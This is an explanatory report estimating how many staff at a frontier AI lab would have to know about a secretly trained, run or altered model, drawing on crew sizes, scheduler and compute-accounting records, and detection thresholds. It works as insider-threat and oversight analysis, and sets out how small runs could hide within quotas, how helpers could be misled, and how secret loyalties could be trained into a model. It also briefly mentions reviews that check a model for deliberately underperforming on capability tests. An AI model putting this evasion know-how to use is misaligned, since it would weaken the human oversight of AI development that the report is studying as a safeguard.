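# How many employees of a frontier AI company must know about a secretly trained or deployed model

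## What a secret model is and what it means to know about one

A secret model is an AI model that someone inside an AI company trains, changes or runs without the approval that the company's own rules require. How many employees would have to know about such a model matters most at frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples). Work on a model takes chips, code, data and people's time, and much of that leaves records. Every employee who learns of the work might refuse to continue it or might report it, so the danger depends partly on how many people would have to keep quiet.

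A model is stored as a set of files that hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. RAND, the American research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. For practical purposes, whoever holds the weights and has enough chips has the model. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes the weights. Labs start with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from very large general datasets. They then do post-training, the later stages that shape its skills and conduct. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

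### Who works at a frontier lab

Labs publish little about how they organize themselves, so this division into six groups is rough. Research staff design the models, write the training code and decide which experiments to run. Infrastructure staff maintain the clusters, which are large sets of AI chips connected to work on one job, and the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs and records who used them. Security staff control who can reach the weights and other sensitive systems, and they investigate anything that looks wrong. Finance staff pay for the chips and, with infrastructure staff, maintain the compute accounting, which consists of the records and reviews that tie chip use to teams, projects and budgets. Leadership, meaning the chief executive and the senior executives, sets priorities and divides the chips among teams. The board oversees the chief executive, and some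 decisions may need its approval.

A few of the tools these groups use directly affect secrecy. A compartment is a group of staff allowed to know about a project that the company withholds from their colleagues. Multi-party authorization is a rule built into software that requires two or more people to approve an action. A tamper-evident log is a record that nobody can alter or delete without leaving a visible sign.

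### Secrecy that the company approves

Most staff at a frontier lab do not know everything about its newest models, and this breaks no rules. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* concludes that employees may hear early about some capabilities but there is a lot they don't know. Outsiders know less. METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objects to labs' ordinary practice of developing models in secret and announcing them only on release.

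Internal deployment comes before a model is announced. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively for the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several other definitions, including Meta's, which covers models available only to Meta personnel, and one that also allows access by a few outside experts. It adds that the exclusive access can be permanent. Stix and colleagues had almost no public information about how many insiders get access, and they sketch possibilities ranging from the whole company to selected teams, a handful of leaders or, at the extreme, the chief executive alone, with even the board excluded.

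In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts how few people might know about a secret AGI, by which he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that by default only leadership, security and a few teams inside an internal silo will know what the latest systems can do, and that a few dozen people will be responsible for determining whether those systems are trustworthy. He guesses that a frontier capability usually exists for about three to nine months before the company announces it, and he predicts that leaders will try to lengthen that gap. He also argues that AGI would let research proceed with fewer humans than earlier secret projects needed, such as Dragonfly (Google's censored search engine for China) and Maven (its image analysis for the Pentagon).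 He acknowledges that he could be wrong if training depends on something inherently hard to conceal, such as learning from millions of customer interactions.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, which is well within the range Kokotajlo guessed. More recent gaps look shorter. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that METR had access for three weeks before release, so the internal period may well have been longer. Delaney and colleagues interpret these cases as evidence that the gap is shortening. But the cases are a poor test of Kokotajlo's guess, because their dates start when staff or testers got access, while he counts from when the capability first exists, which could be partway through training.

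The trend may also reverse. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public deployment. Participants also named pressures against keeping these models internal, including commercial need and insiders who leak milestones.

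### Secrecy that nobody approved

In everything discussed so far, the company's leaders chose the secrecy. Unsanctioned work lacks the approval that the company's rules require, and whoever does it has to hide it from the people or bodies responsible for giving that approval. The security team, which helps keep the secret in Kokotajlo's forecast, may be the first group they have to hide an unsanctioned model from. His figure of a few dozen people is therefore not an estimate of how many would know about unsanctioned work, although the forecast does suggest how little the rest of the staff might hear about a major project.

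Approval can be a specific, dated step. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before internal deployment, which included checks for whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that skipped a required review of this kind, or that needed the board's approval and never got it, would be unsanctioned even if three hundred employees used it. The board may also have properly approved a model that only four employees know about.

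### Four cases

A secret model could be any of four rather different things:

- Case A: someone trains a new frontier model from scratch, with its own pre-training and post-training.
- Case B: someone takes the weights of an existing model and trains them further, which yields a private variant.
- Case C: someone runs an existing model secretly for a few people, with no training at all.
- Case D: someone makes a hidden change to a model that the whole company uses.

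The four cases differ in scale and in who benefits. A new frontier model needs a large part of the lab's resources. A private variant or a secretly run copy serves a small group, while everyone else uses the official model. In case D, all the staff use the altered model, so there is no separate one to find. This case is a failure of what *AI Integrity* (2026) calls AI integrity, which it defines as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's behavior. The modification that worries people most is a secret loyalty, a hidden and deliberately trained tendency to advance one actor's interests.

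But a model's behavior can change without any change to its weights. Stix and colleagues mention reports that xAI's Grok 3 for a time had a one-sentence instruction in its system prompt, the standing text that precedes each user's request. The instruction told the model to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed it.

All four cases have approved counterparts. Labs routinely train new models. For research, they also make variants without the usual safeguards. For example, Anthropic kept "helpful only" snapshots of Mythos Preview and used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Companies can also restrict a model to selected teams, and they update the models that everybody uses. So a secret model may look like ordinary work to an employee who comes across it. The difference is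 that it wasn't approved, and employees won't see that unless someone checks for approval.

### Four degrees of knowledge

Employees can differ in what they know about a secret model and whether they help with it. A knowing participant helps and knows that the model is unsanctioned. A misled helper believes that the company has authorized the work. An observer knows that the training run or deployment exists but does not help with it. A potential finder could discover it from records but has not looked.

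Suppose a team lead secretly trains a private variant of the company's best model. One engineer on her team helps, knowing that nobody approved it. Three colleagues repair the data pipeline for her, believing the project is official. Six people in infrastructure notice the job on the cluster but don't suspect anything. Another forty could find the mismatch by comparing the scheduler's records with the list of approved projects, but none of them has done so.

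The number of people who know about a secret model depends on what counts as knowing. In the same case, two people may be in on the secret, five may have worked on the model, eleven may have at least seen that it exists, and fifty-one may be in a position to expose it. An author could therefore cite two people to argue that keeping a model secret is easy, or fifty-one to reassure readers that it is hard.

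These counts also change over time. If one of the three colleagues hears over lunch that the official project does not exist, she is no longer a misled helper and must decide whether to go along with the secret work or report it. An auditor who asks the right question can get all forty potential finders to look. Any count of who knows therefore applies only to a particular moment, and a model that runs for a year gives people far more chances to find out than one that runs for a weekend.

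### Why the number matters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives the fullest argument for why the number of people who must know matters. It examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It argues that even dictators need military personnel, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has limited leaders throughout history. Leaders would no longer need these people's cooperation if AI could do their jobs. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI labs, where fully automated research could let a small group develop ever more advanced models without involving any other humans. Its leading example is a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce.

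In April 2025, Forethought did not think that labs had reached this point. It judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult at that time, partly because the training took a large amount of technical work. The need for many skilled people was therefore a partial safeguard, though no one had designed it as one. Forethought recommends that labs now build in this safeguard deliberately by having different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of it.

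Distinguishing the four degrees exposes a gap in the argument, because people can refuse only what they know they are taking part in. If one of fifty helpers knows what the project is and the rest are misled, human conscience is a much weaker safeguard than if all fifty knew. The other forty-nine still matter because they may start asking questions.

Reporting depends on having someone willing to listen. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to bring in the White House early, partly so that the President's first thought about a whistleblower will be "Traitor!" His prediction applies to secrets kept by a project's leaders. If an engineer were hiding a private project, almost anyone senior would want to hear about it.

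### Who starts it

The number of accomplices a secret model requires may depend on who wants it. A chief executive can order work, move chips between teams and set up a compartment, and staff will normally assume that the chief executive's instructions are authorized. Forethought adds that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to models, on grounds such as productivity. But if the company's rules let the chief executive approve a model alone, the model is sanctioned, even if few people know about it and its purpose is bad. It is unsanctioned only if the rules reserve the decision for the board or some other body.

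A team lead has the same powers on a smaller scale. She has some chips and some people who usually do what she asks, but her superiors can ask what the chips were for. An engineer has personal permissions on the company's systems but can't give orders to anyone, so each colleague whose help the engineer needs must either agree to take part or believe something false.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks company leadership alongside state actors among its chief worries, because senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training infrastructure and can bypass security and monitoring requirements. According to the post, an individual researcher probably could not train a secret loyalty into a model without a lot of help from AI. That judgement covers the technical difficulty of one version of case D, not whether a lone engineer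 could do something simpler, such as run a model that already exists.

### The missing headcount

Nobody seems to have published a headcount for any of the four cases. The nearest figure is in the same LessWrong post, which estimates that a secret loyalty might serve any of 500 to 2,000 people, or about 25 without the technical insiders who have access to training infrastructure. But these are possible beneficiaries, and most of them would know nothing about it. Kokotajlo's few dozen are people a company has assigned to check an approved system.

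Better data may exist inside the labs. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people have access at each permission level, but to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of the safeguards could help a malicious insider. Even a diligent company might therefore never publish the number, and it would only be an upper limit on how many people know. One has to build the count by asking, for each thing a secret model needs, from chips to storage to someone who can fix it when it breaks, who must help, who would see traces of it, and who would believe a false account of its purpose.

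## Engineers needed for a large training run

Training a new frontier model from scratch (Case A) takes more engineering than the other three cases. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, a model with 500 billion weights usually takes at least several dozen people, and large companies often assign hundreds. The specialists include people who design the architecture, clean the data, operate the cluster and speed up the low-level code that runs on the chips (杨亮, *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, 2026). A secret run would need the products of all this work but might not need the people who did it, because much of what they made stays on the company's systems and later runs can use it.

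### Hundreds of people, or five to ten

OpenAI staff discussed both situations in April 2025, on a company podcast about GPT-4.5, the successor to GPT-4. One speaker said that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automated notes on the podcast. The notes garble some technical terms, and the figure of hundreds is sometimes given elsewhere for GPT-4 instead. Whichever model the speaker meant, OpenAI was building it for the first time.

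Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, said that redoing GPT-4 would probably take only five to ten people. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, which cites Business Insider for the figure, quotes him as explaining that OpenAI had already used much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research programme to train GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's calibre, with far fewer people. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that doing something becomes immensely easier once you know someone else has done it.

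Paino's estimate was a spoken guess about repeating a known recipe with existing software. GPT-4 had been public for two years by then, and OpenAI had since built tools for a run that aimed at a tenfold jump beyond it, which made retraining GPT-4 a modest job. A repeat of GPT-4 would have relied heavily on software written by the hundreds of people behind GPT-4.5, but most of them would not have had to know about the run.

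A secret copy of GPT-4 would not have been a frontier model in April 2025, though. Matching OpenAI's largest model would have required repeating the GPT-4.5 run, which had strained the company's tools. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said on the podcast that the run was at the edge of what his team could keep up with. So five to ten people are probably too few to reproduce a lab's newest model, and far too few to surpass it unless AI does most of the engineering.

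### Data, design and software

Most of the work on a frontier model comes before the run. OpenAI started the GPT-4.5 project about two years before the podcast, when it knew a big new cluster was coming, and the team worked for about a year before training began.

Data engineers collect text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind the model will see. If the lab already has an official model, they finished most of this long ago and the dataset is in storage. They don't need to know that a second run reads it. Somebody on the secret crew still has to handle the mixture, because it changes as training goes on. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe how a typical pre-training recipe unfolds at large companies such as theirs, which owns TikTok:

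1. In a small warm-up, engineers check that their changes to the algorithm work.
2. The model trains at full scale on a broad body of text.
3. Engineers raise the share of science, code and mathematics, or add images.
4. The model learns to handle much longer inputs, and the job moves to more machines.
5. Some labs finish with extra training on selected data.

The code and settings change from stage to stage, but one person with a record of what the official run did at each point could probably manage the data. A speaker on the OpenAI podcast said that chips no longer limited the best models the company could produce, and that data had started to. A run meant to surpass the official model would therefore need people who could supply new data or new ways to learn more from the old data.

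Researchers choose the model's architecture and settings, and they test their choices on smaller models first. They use the results to fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts how well a larger model will do. OpenAI also carried out several very large trial runs for GPT-4.5, and its researchers and systems engineers worked closely on the design for six to nine months before launch. To choose an architecture, people have to know how big the model will be and which chips it will run on, although they could still be wrong about whether the company approved it. A repeat run needs almost none of this work, since the architecture and settings are already in a configuration file. It needs one or two people who understand the file well enough to notice when something in it no longer fits.

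Distributed-training software splits one computation across thousands of chips. It can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different data, divide the arithmetic within a layer among several chips, or put successive layers on different chips. Large runs combine these methods. The software's engineers write it for every team that trains models, so they don't need to know about any particular run. A group training a model secretly would only need someone who can use the software well.

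When a training run is much larger than earlier ones, the company again needs the engineers who wrote its training software. No single cluster had enough chips for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the run over more than one, and Tootoonchian said that the team could not have done this with exactly the software that had trained GPT-4. Wan and colleagues found that methods tuned in small tests often work poorly at full scale, so engineers have to keep adjusting them during the run. A repeat run of the same size on the same chips could reuse these adjustments.

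### Launch and supervision

The start of a run is especially hard on staff when the chips are new. New hardware fails often at first, though Deciphr AI quotes an OpenAI speaker who says the failure rate drops significantly later on. OpenAI also almost always launches with many unresolved issues and works on them during training, because fixing everything first would delay the run unreasonably. A secret run that used an older cluster and tested software should have far fewer problems at the start. The people who launch it would have to know its size and settings, but launching it wouldn't show them who approved it.

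Chips and software keep failing throughout the run. Meta trained Llama 3, its 405-billion-weight model of 2024, on 16,384 chips, and Wan and colleagues cite its report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Over the run's 54 days, that is about 466 failures, or eight or nine a day. If a person had to respond to each one, someone would have to be awake at all hours. Keeping one position staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or five allowing for holidays and illness. That is already the low end of Paino's range, and it covers only the work of keeping the run going.

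Labs have automated much of this work. ByteDance's ByteRobust system monitors training jobs and starts a repair when something breaks. If it can't quickly identify the exact machines at fault, it removes the whole suspect group, because a longer search would leave thousands of other chips idle. Spare machines that have already passed checks take over, and training continues from a recent saved copy of the model. If a code change caused the problem, ByteRobust can restore the earlier version. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time in productive training. Failures and restarts therefore took up about three days.

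Three days out of ninety is few enough that a crew could let the software manage the run alone on many nights. But the figure measures the chips' time and doesn't include the hours engineers worked. It also comes from the people who built the system, who presumably chose a run that showed it at its best.

Engineers are needed for failures that produce no clear error message. When there is a message, detecting the failure takes about a minute and finding its source takes 2 to 15 minutes. More than 10% of incidents at ByteDance had no such message. In these cases, a job may stop making progress or a damaged chip may return wrong numbers. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one stalled job by hand, and in another case took over eight hours of stress tests to find the machines that were miscalculating. Automation handles the routine failures, and the engineers who know the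 system best handle the rest.

Some of those engineers will come from outside the infrastructure team. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of 92 incidents (stalled jobs, illegal memory access and invalid numbers) from a single month on jobs with more than 2,000 chips. The users' own code caused 47 of them and the infrastructure caused 45. An infrastructure engineer can replace a broken machine without knowing what the job is for, but fixing a bug in the model's code requires reading the code, and an experienced reader would see roughly what kind of model it is.

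Engineers also stop runs deliberately. In three months ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts across all its language-model training jobs, about 17% of all incidents. Most were to make the code faster or test a new configuration, which is why Wan and colleagues compare training to a scientific experiment. Over ten days, breakdowns and deliberate changes split one job on 1,000 chips into 28 runs. After some of the deliberate stops, the engineers went back several steps and repeated them to check that the new code gave exactly the same results as the old.

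A team repeating a known recipe can skip most of these changes and accept a slower run. On a first attempt, the run may not finish in a reasonable time without them. An OpenAI speaker recalled that the estimated time to finish GPT-4.5 fell from something like two years to something tangible as the team fixed problems.

Difficult bugs tend to increase the number of people who know about a run. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers had several errors that looked unrelated, and they voted on the likely cause. The actual cause, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library. The bug appeared only on a code path that most users never run, and fixing it removed all the errors. A crew of seven might have found it too, but engineers normally ask more colleagues for help with such a problem, and each of them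 would then learn that the run exists.

Someone also has to judge whether the model is learning properly. The OpenAI team watched many measurements throughout the run, and one member compared interpreting them to reading tea leaves. Another said that about half the time, things looked really bad and then turned out to be fine. A small crew repeating an official run can compare its curves with the official ones, which makes this job much easier. A crew doing a new frontier run can compare its curves only with forecasts from smaller models.

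### Post-training and evaluation

Paino worked on pre-training, so his figure of five to ten people probably leaves out some of those who would turn the pre-trained model into a useful assistant. Post-training staff choose the tasks the model practises, write the rules that score its answers, and read samples to see what it has learned. Many of the tasks and scoring programs would already exist at a frontier lab, and the people who wrote them for the official model would not have to know that a secret model was being trained on them.

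Reinforcement learning, a large part of modern post-training, is harder to keep running in one respect. The model attempts tasks and then learns from the scores. Some chips produce the attempts while others update the weights, and a failure in either group can hold up the whole job. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes RobustRL, a system that recovers each group of chips separately and preserves the attempts already under way. The paper reports productive training 80% of the time on a mathematics task under extreme conditions, a 20% improvement on ByteRobust. This suggests that software can take over some of the supervision of post-training as well, but it is weak evidence about a frontier-sized job because the model had only 8 billion weights, about a fiftieth of the size of Llama 3.

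Evaluation takes the fewest extra people. A basic test measures how well the model predicts text it has never seen. OpenAI's researchers are careful to keep this text out of the training data, because a model that has memorized the test looks smarter than it is, and they have found the company's private code particularly useful as test text. Once a lab has automated tests, one engineer can run them on any model without telling the people who wrote them.

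A small secret crew would know less about its model than the lab knows about an official one. Automated tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of, and OpenAI's staff said GPT-4.5 had nuanced abilities that none of them had expected. An official model also goes to safety teams and sometimes to outside testers such as METR. If a secret crew wanted such reviews, each one would add people who know about the model and whose job is to ask questions about it.

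### Why contributor lists give too high a number

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the Chinese company behind the Kimi models), publish contributors' names with their technical reports. These lists credit all kinds of work on a model over the whole project, so they don't show how many engineers the training run needed. A person who spent two weeks on a data filter may be listed next to someone who supervised the run for three months.

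The ByteRobust paper, which covers only the software that keeps training jobs running, has 35 authors, three of them affiliated with the University of Hong Kong. ByteDance ran 778,135 language-model training jobs during the three months the paper studied. Those jobs could benefit from the authors' work without any of them knowing what a particular job was for. A frontier model also depends on software for storage, data processing, scheduling and testing, each with its own authors. A report that credits them all will list many times more people than would be needed to repeat the training run.

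Contributor lists can also leave out people who know about a run. A finance manager who pays for the chips, or an executive who asks why another project is short of them, may know about the run without doing work that a technical report would credit. The lists are therefore a poor guide to how many people know about a model, and only a loose upper limit on how many engineers must operate the run.

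### The crew for case A

The number of people needed in case A depends mostly on how far the secret model goes beyond what the lab has already done. Paino's figure of five to ten is the only small one from someone who has led a comparable project. A complete model would also need a few people for post-training and one or two for evaluation, which might bring the total to 10 to 20. The range for a repeat of the lab's newest model is a guess, based on its software being less settled and its failures less familiar.

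| Aim of the secret run | People who must operate it | People whose earlier work it reuses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an older model | 5–10 for pre-training; perhaps 10–20 in all | Hundreds |
| Repeat the lab's newest model | Perhaps 20–50 | Hundreds |
| Go beyond the lab's newest model | Hundreds, if GPT-4.5 is a fair guide | Mostly the same people |

By far the lowest of these figures is a recent claim from Mirendil, a startup that wants to sell AI that does the work of an AI researcher (The Next Web, 2026). Mirendil says that one researcher with AI agents trained a coding model of 100 to 500 billion weights in three and a half months. The company has an obvious interest in the claim, and 杨亮 notes that it had not yet started post-training.

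Everyone who operates the run has to know that a model is in training, and most would know that it is large. The person who decided to go ahead without approval knows that the run is unsanctioned, as does anyone they tell, but the other operators could in principle be misled into thinking it was approved. The run also reuses earlier work by hundreds of people who take no part in it. Some of them could discover it, and others have moved to different projects or left the company.

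A crew of 15 repeating an earlier training run could include two people who know the run is secret and 13 who have been misled. The 13 would still spend months working on a large model, and any of them might mention it to a colleague who knows the company's official projects. A new frontier model might require a crew of 300, and it is hard to imagine that none of them would mention it to such a colleague.

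## Infrastructure staff, compute accounting and the size of the run

A crew needs chips to train a model, and at a frontier lab other teams want the same chips. Infrastructure staff divide them up with the scheduler, which treats each program someone wants to run as a job. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) found that jobs on a cluster at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, included training models, preparing data and running finished models, some for research and some for products. A secret training run would be one more job in such a mix, and the number of people who noticed it would depend mostly on its size.

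### How a job gets its chips

Labs don't publish their own procedures, but most shared clusters follow similar steps:

1. A manager gives a team a quota, which is the number of chips it may use at once. This leaves a request, the name of the person who approved it and usually a stated purpose.
2. An engineer submits a job and asks for a number of chips. The scheduler records the engineer's account, the project, the program and the time.
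3. The scheduler places the job in a queue according to its priority, and an urgent job can push others off their chips. It records how long the job waited and which jobs it displaced.
4. The scheduler assigns particular machines, close together on the network if the job is large. It records which ones, and when the job started.
5. While the job runs, monitoring software measures how busy and how hot each chip is, and logs any failures.
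6. When the job ends, the accounting system charges its chip-hours to the project.

An engineer can go through steps 2 to 6 without speaking to anyone, as long as the job fits within the team's quota. The software writes the records even if nobody reads them. If the job needs more than the quota, a manager has to approve more chips and will want to know what they are for. That manager either is let in on the secret or becomes a misled helper.

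### Chips, money and power

Suppose each chip contributes 10^15 operations per second to training the model. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP then takes 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. That is about 5.8 million chip-days, or 58,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 as large, takes about 116 chip-days, or 64 chips for under two days.

Converting these figures to money and power takes a few more assumptions. Analysts usually count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak and that one chip costs $1.50 to $3 per hour. If H100s run at 35% of their peak, one of the faster chips in this example does the work of about 2.9 of them.

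Fleet sizes come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for that date, which is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips and time | Value of the chip time | Power | Share of OpenAI's fleet, December 2025 |
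|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 64 for 1.8 days | $12,000–24,000 | 0.2 MW | 0.01% |
| 10^24 | 1,000 for 12 days | $1.2–2.4 million | 3 MW | 0.2% |
| 10^25 | 5,800 for 20 days | $12–24 million | 18 MW | 1% |
| 10^26 | 11,600 for 100 days | $120–240 million | 36 MW | 2% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 58,000 for 100 days | $600 million–1.2 billion | 180 MW | 10% |

The costs could easily be too low. They would more than double if the chips ran at 15% of peak performance, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip-hour prices rose by about 30% this year. The largest run in the table is a realistic size for a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and 100,000 H100s running for 165 days would use almost the same number of chip-hours as the run in the last row.

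The share of a company's chips that a training run needs depends on the company and the date. The largest run would have needed about 14% of Anthropic's chips in December 2025 and 27% of SpaceXAI's. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and if it does so again in 2026, the same run will need less than 2.5% of OpenAI's chips by that December. A run that would have tied up a whole lab two years ago can therefore become a medium-sized project as the lab adds chips.

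### Who would see the run

Cluster operators would probably be the first to notice a secret run, because they deal with broken machines. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a job on 58,000 chips would have about 30 hardware failures a day. A job on 64 chips would have about one a month, so a two-day run would probably finish without any. Automation handles many failures, but an operator who looked after the large job's machines for a week would know the job existed.

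Capacity planners, who forecast how many chips each team will need, would know about the large run before it started, because no ordinary team has a quota of 58,000 chips. Someone with authority over the whole fleet would have to take the chips from other projects, and the planners would have to work out which projects. A chief executive could simply order this, but a team lead who asked for a tenth of the company's chips would have to explain why to several people senior to her.

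Finance staff might see little sign of a secret run. Many of a lab's chips come under long contracts, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists several under which Anthropic owes a minimum payment regardless of use. A secret run on chips the company already rents adds nothing to those bills, so an accountant who compared invoices with contracts would find them in order. The $600 million to $1.2 billion in the table is then the value of the other work the chips could have done. To notice the run, finance staff would have to charge chip time to individual projects and compare the charges with approved budgets. They might also ask questions if a shortage forced the company to rent extra chips at short notice, which usually costs more per unit, according to Anthropic's filing.

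Teams competing for the same chips have the best reason to complain. In its filing, Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. If 10% of the fleet becomes unavailable for three months, some researchers will wait longer for their experiments or the company will have less capacity to sell. A research lead whose jobs are stuck in the queue will notice that chips are missing and want to know who got them, even if the company hides the project's name from her.

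Data-centre operators can see how much electricity the chips use and how much heat they produce. The largest run would draw about 180 megawatts, roughly the demand of 140,000 average American homes by Epoch AI's conversion. Chips working on one training job pause together to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, unlike that of chips running many small jobs. But operators expect to see large training jobs in a data centre built for training.

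The cloud provider's staff are in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. The provider knows which machines the lab has rented, and its engineers repair them, but it has no list of the lab's approved projects. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceXAI, so some of the people who could notice an unusually large job work for a competitor. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips owned by their parent companies, which also employ the equivalent staff.

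For the 58,000-chip run, the operators on all shifts, the planners, the leads of the teams that lost chips and the provider's engineers would probably number more than a hundred. This is a guess, since no lab has published the numbers. Almost all of them would be observers or misled helpers, because none of their jobs requires them to check who approved the model. The 64-chip run might have no observers.

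### How large a run could pass as ordinary research

Most of the computing that labs use for research and development doesn't go into the models they release. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of its released models made up 9.6% of that. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of R&D computing. The OpenAI figures are rough because they come from documents shown to investors before the year ended.

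The remaining $4.5 billion or so is about $12 million a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost as much as one or two days of this spending, and a run of 10^26 about 10 to 20 days. The largest run in the table would have cost more than all of OpenAI's final runs in that period combined, and nobody could have mistaken it for a routine experiment.

Budgets have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, which is about $33 million a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs less than one day of that spending. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the budget were divided equally among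 all staff, including those in sales, one employee's share for two to four days would pay for the 10^22 FLOP run.

A run of a given size is much more conspicuous at a small company. A run of 10^25 FLOP would have taken less than 0.5% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024, but 9% to 17% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D computing in a year.

A serious weakness of these comparisons is that a budget doesn't show the size of individual experiments. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would have stood out if OpenAI spent the $4.5 billion on thousands of small runs, but it might not have if the company spent the money on a few dozen large ones. Published records from smaller clusters suggest that large runs are rare. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that pre-training made up only 0.9% of the jobs on one cluster and 3.2% on another, but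 used 69.5% and 94.0% of the chip time. Pre-training jobs often needed more than 100 chips, while tests of finished models typically needed fewer than four.

Large training jobs also differ from small ones in how fully they use their chips. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organization used to develop language models. The median job on 17 to 32 machines kept its chips busy 98.4% of the time, while small jobs spent most of their time using less than a fifth of their chips' capacity. Sorting the records by chip time would put the large training jobs at the top. A frontier lab's list would be longer, and a 100-chip job would rank far from the top.

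Whether anyone notices a run therefore depends on how large it is relative to the normal variation in the chip use they monitor. Suppose a team has a quota of 500 chips and its use varies by 50 from day to day. A 64-chip job takes 13% of the quota, and a colleague waiting for chips may well ask about it. In a fleet of 600,000 chips, the same job is 0.01%, far below any change that a capacity planner would investigate. The people most likely to notice a small run are the few who share its quota. A department's managers would notice only a run that exceeds the normal variation in the whole department's use, and capacity planners only one that exceeds the normal variation across the fleet.

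Small runs are also easy to miss among the compute that large jobs waste. ByteDance's three-month job on 9,600 chips lost about three days to failures and restarts, enough time to complete the 10^22 run dozens of times on the same chips.

### Two cases of unauthorized mining

Nobody has published a case of a secretly trained frontier model, but people have secretly used institutional supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency. Like training, mining needs a lot of computing and is worth more to the person doing it if somebody else pays for the machines.

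In February 2014, someone at Harvard mined dogecoin on Odyssey, a research cluster with 14,000 processor cores, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* quotes an email to the cluster's users from James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing, which said the operation was "consuming significant resources". Harvard permanently removed the person's access to its research computing. Cuff and his colleagues declined to comment, so it isn't public who noticed the mining or how long it took them. The email's wording suggests that the miner was caught at least partly because of how much computing the operation used. One researcher thought many days of mining might have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars.

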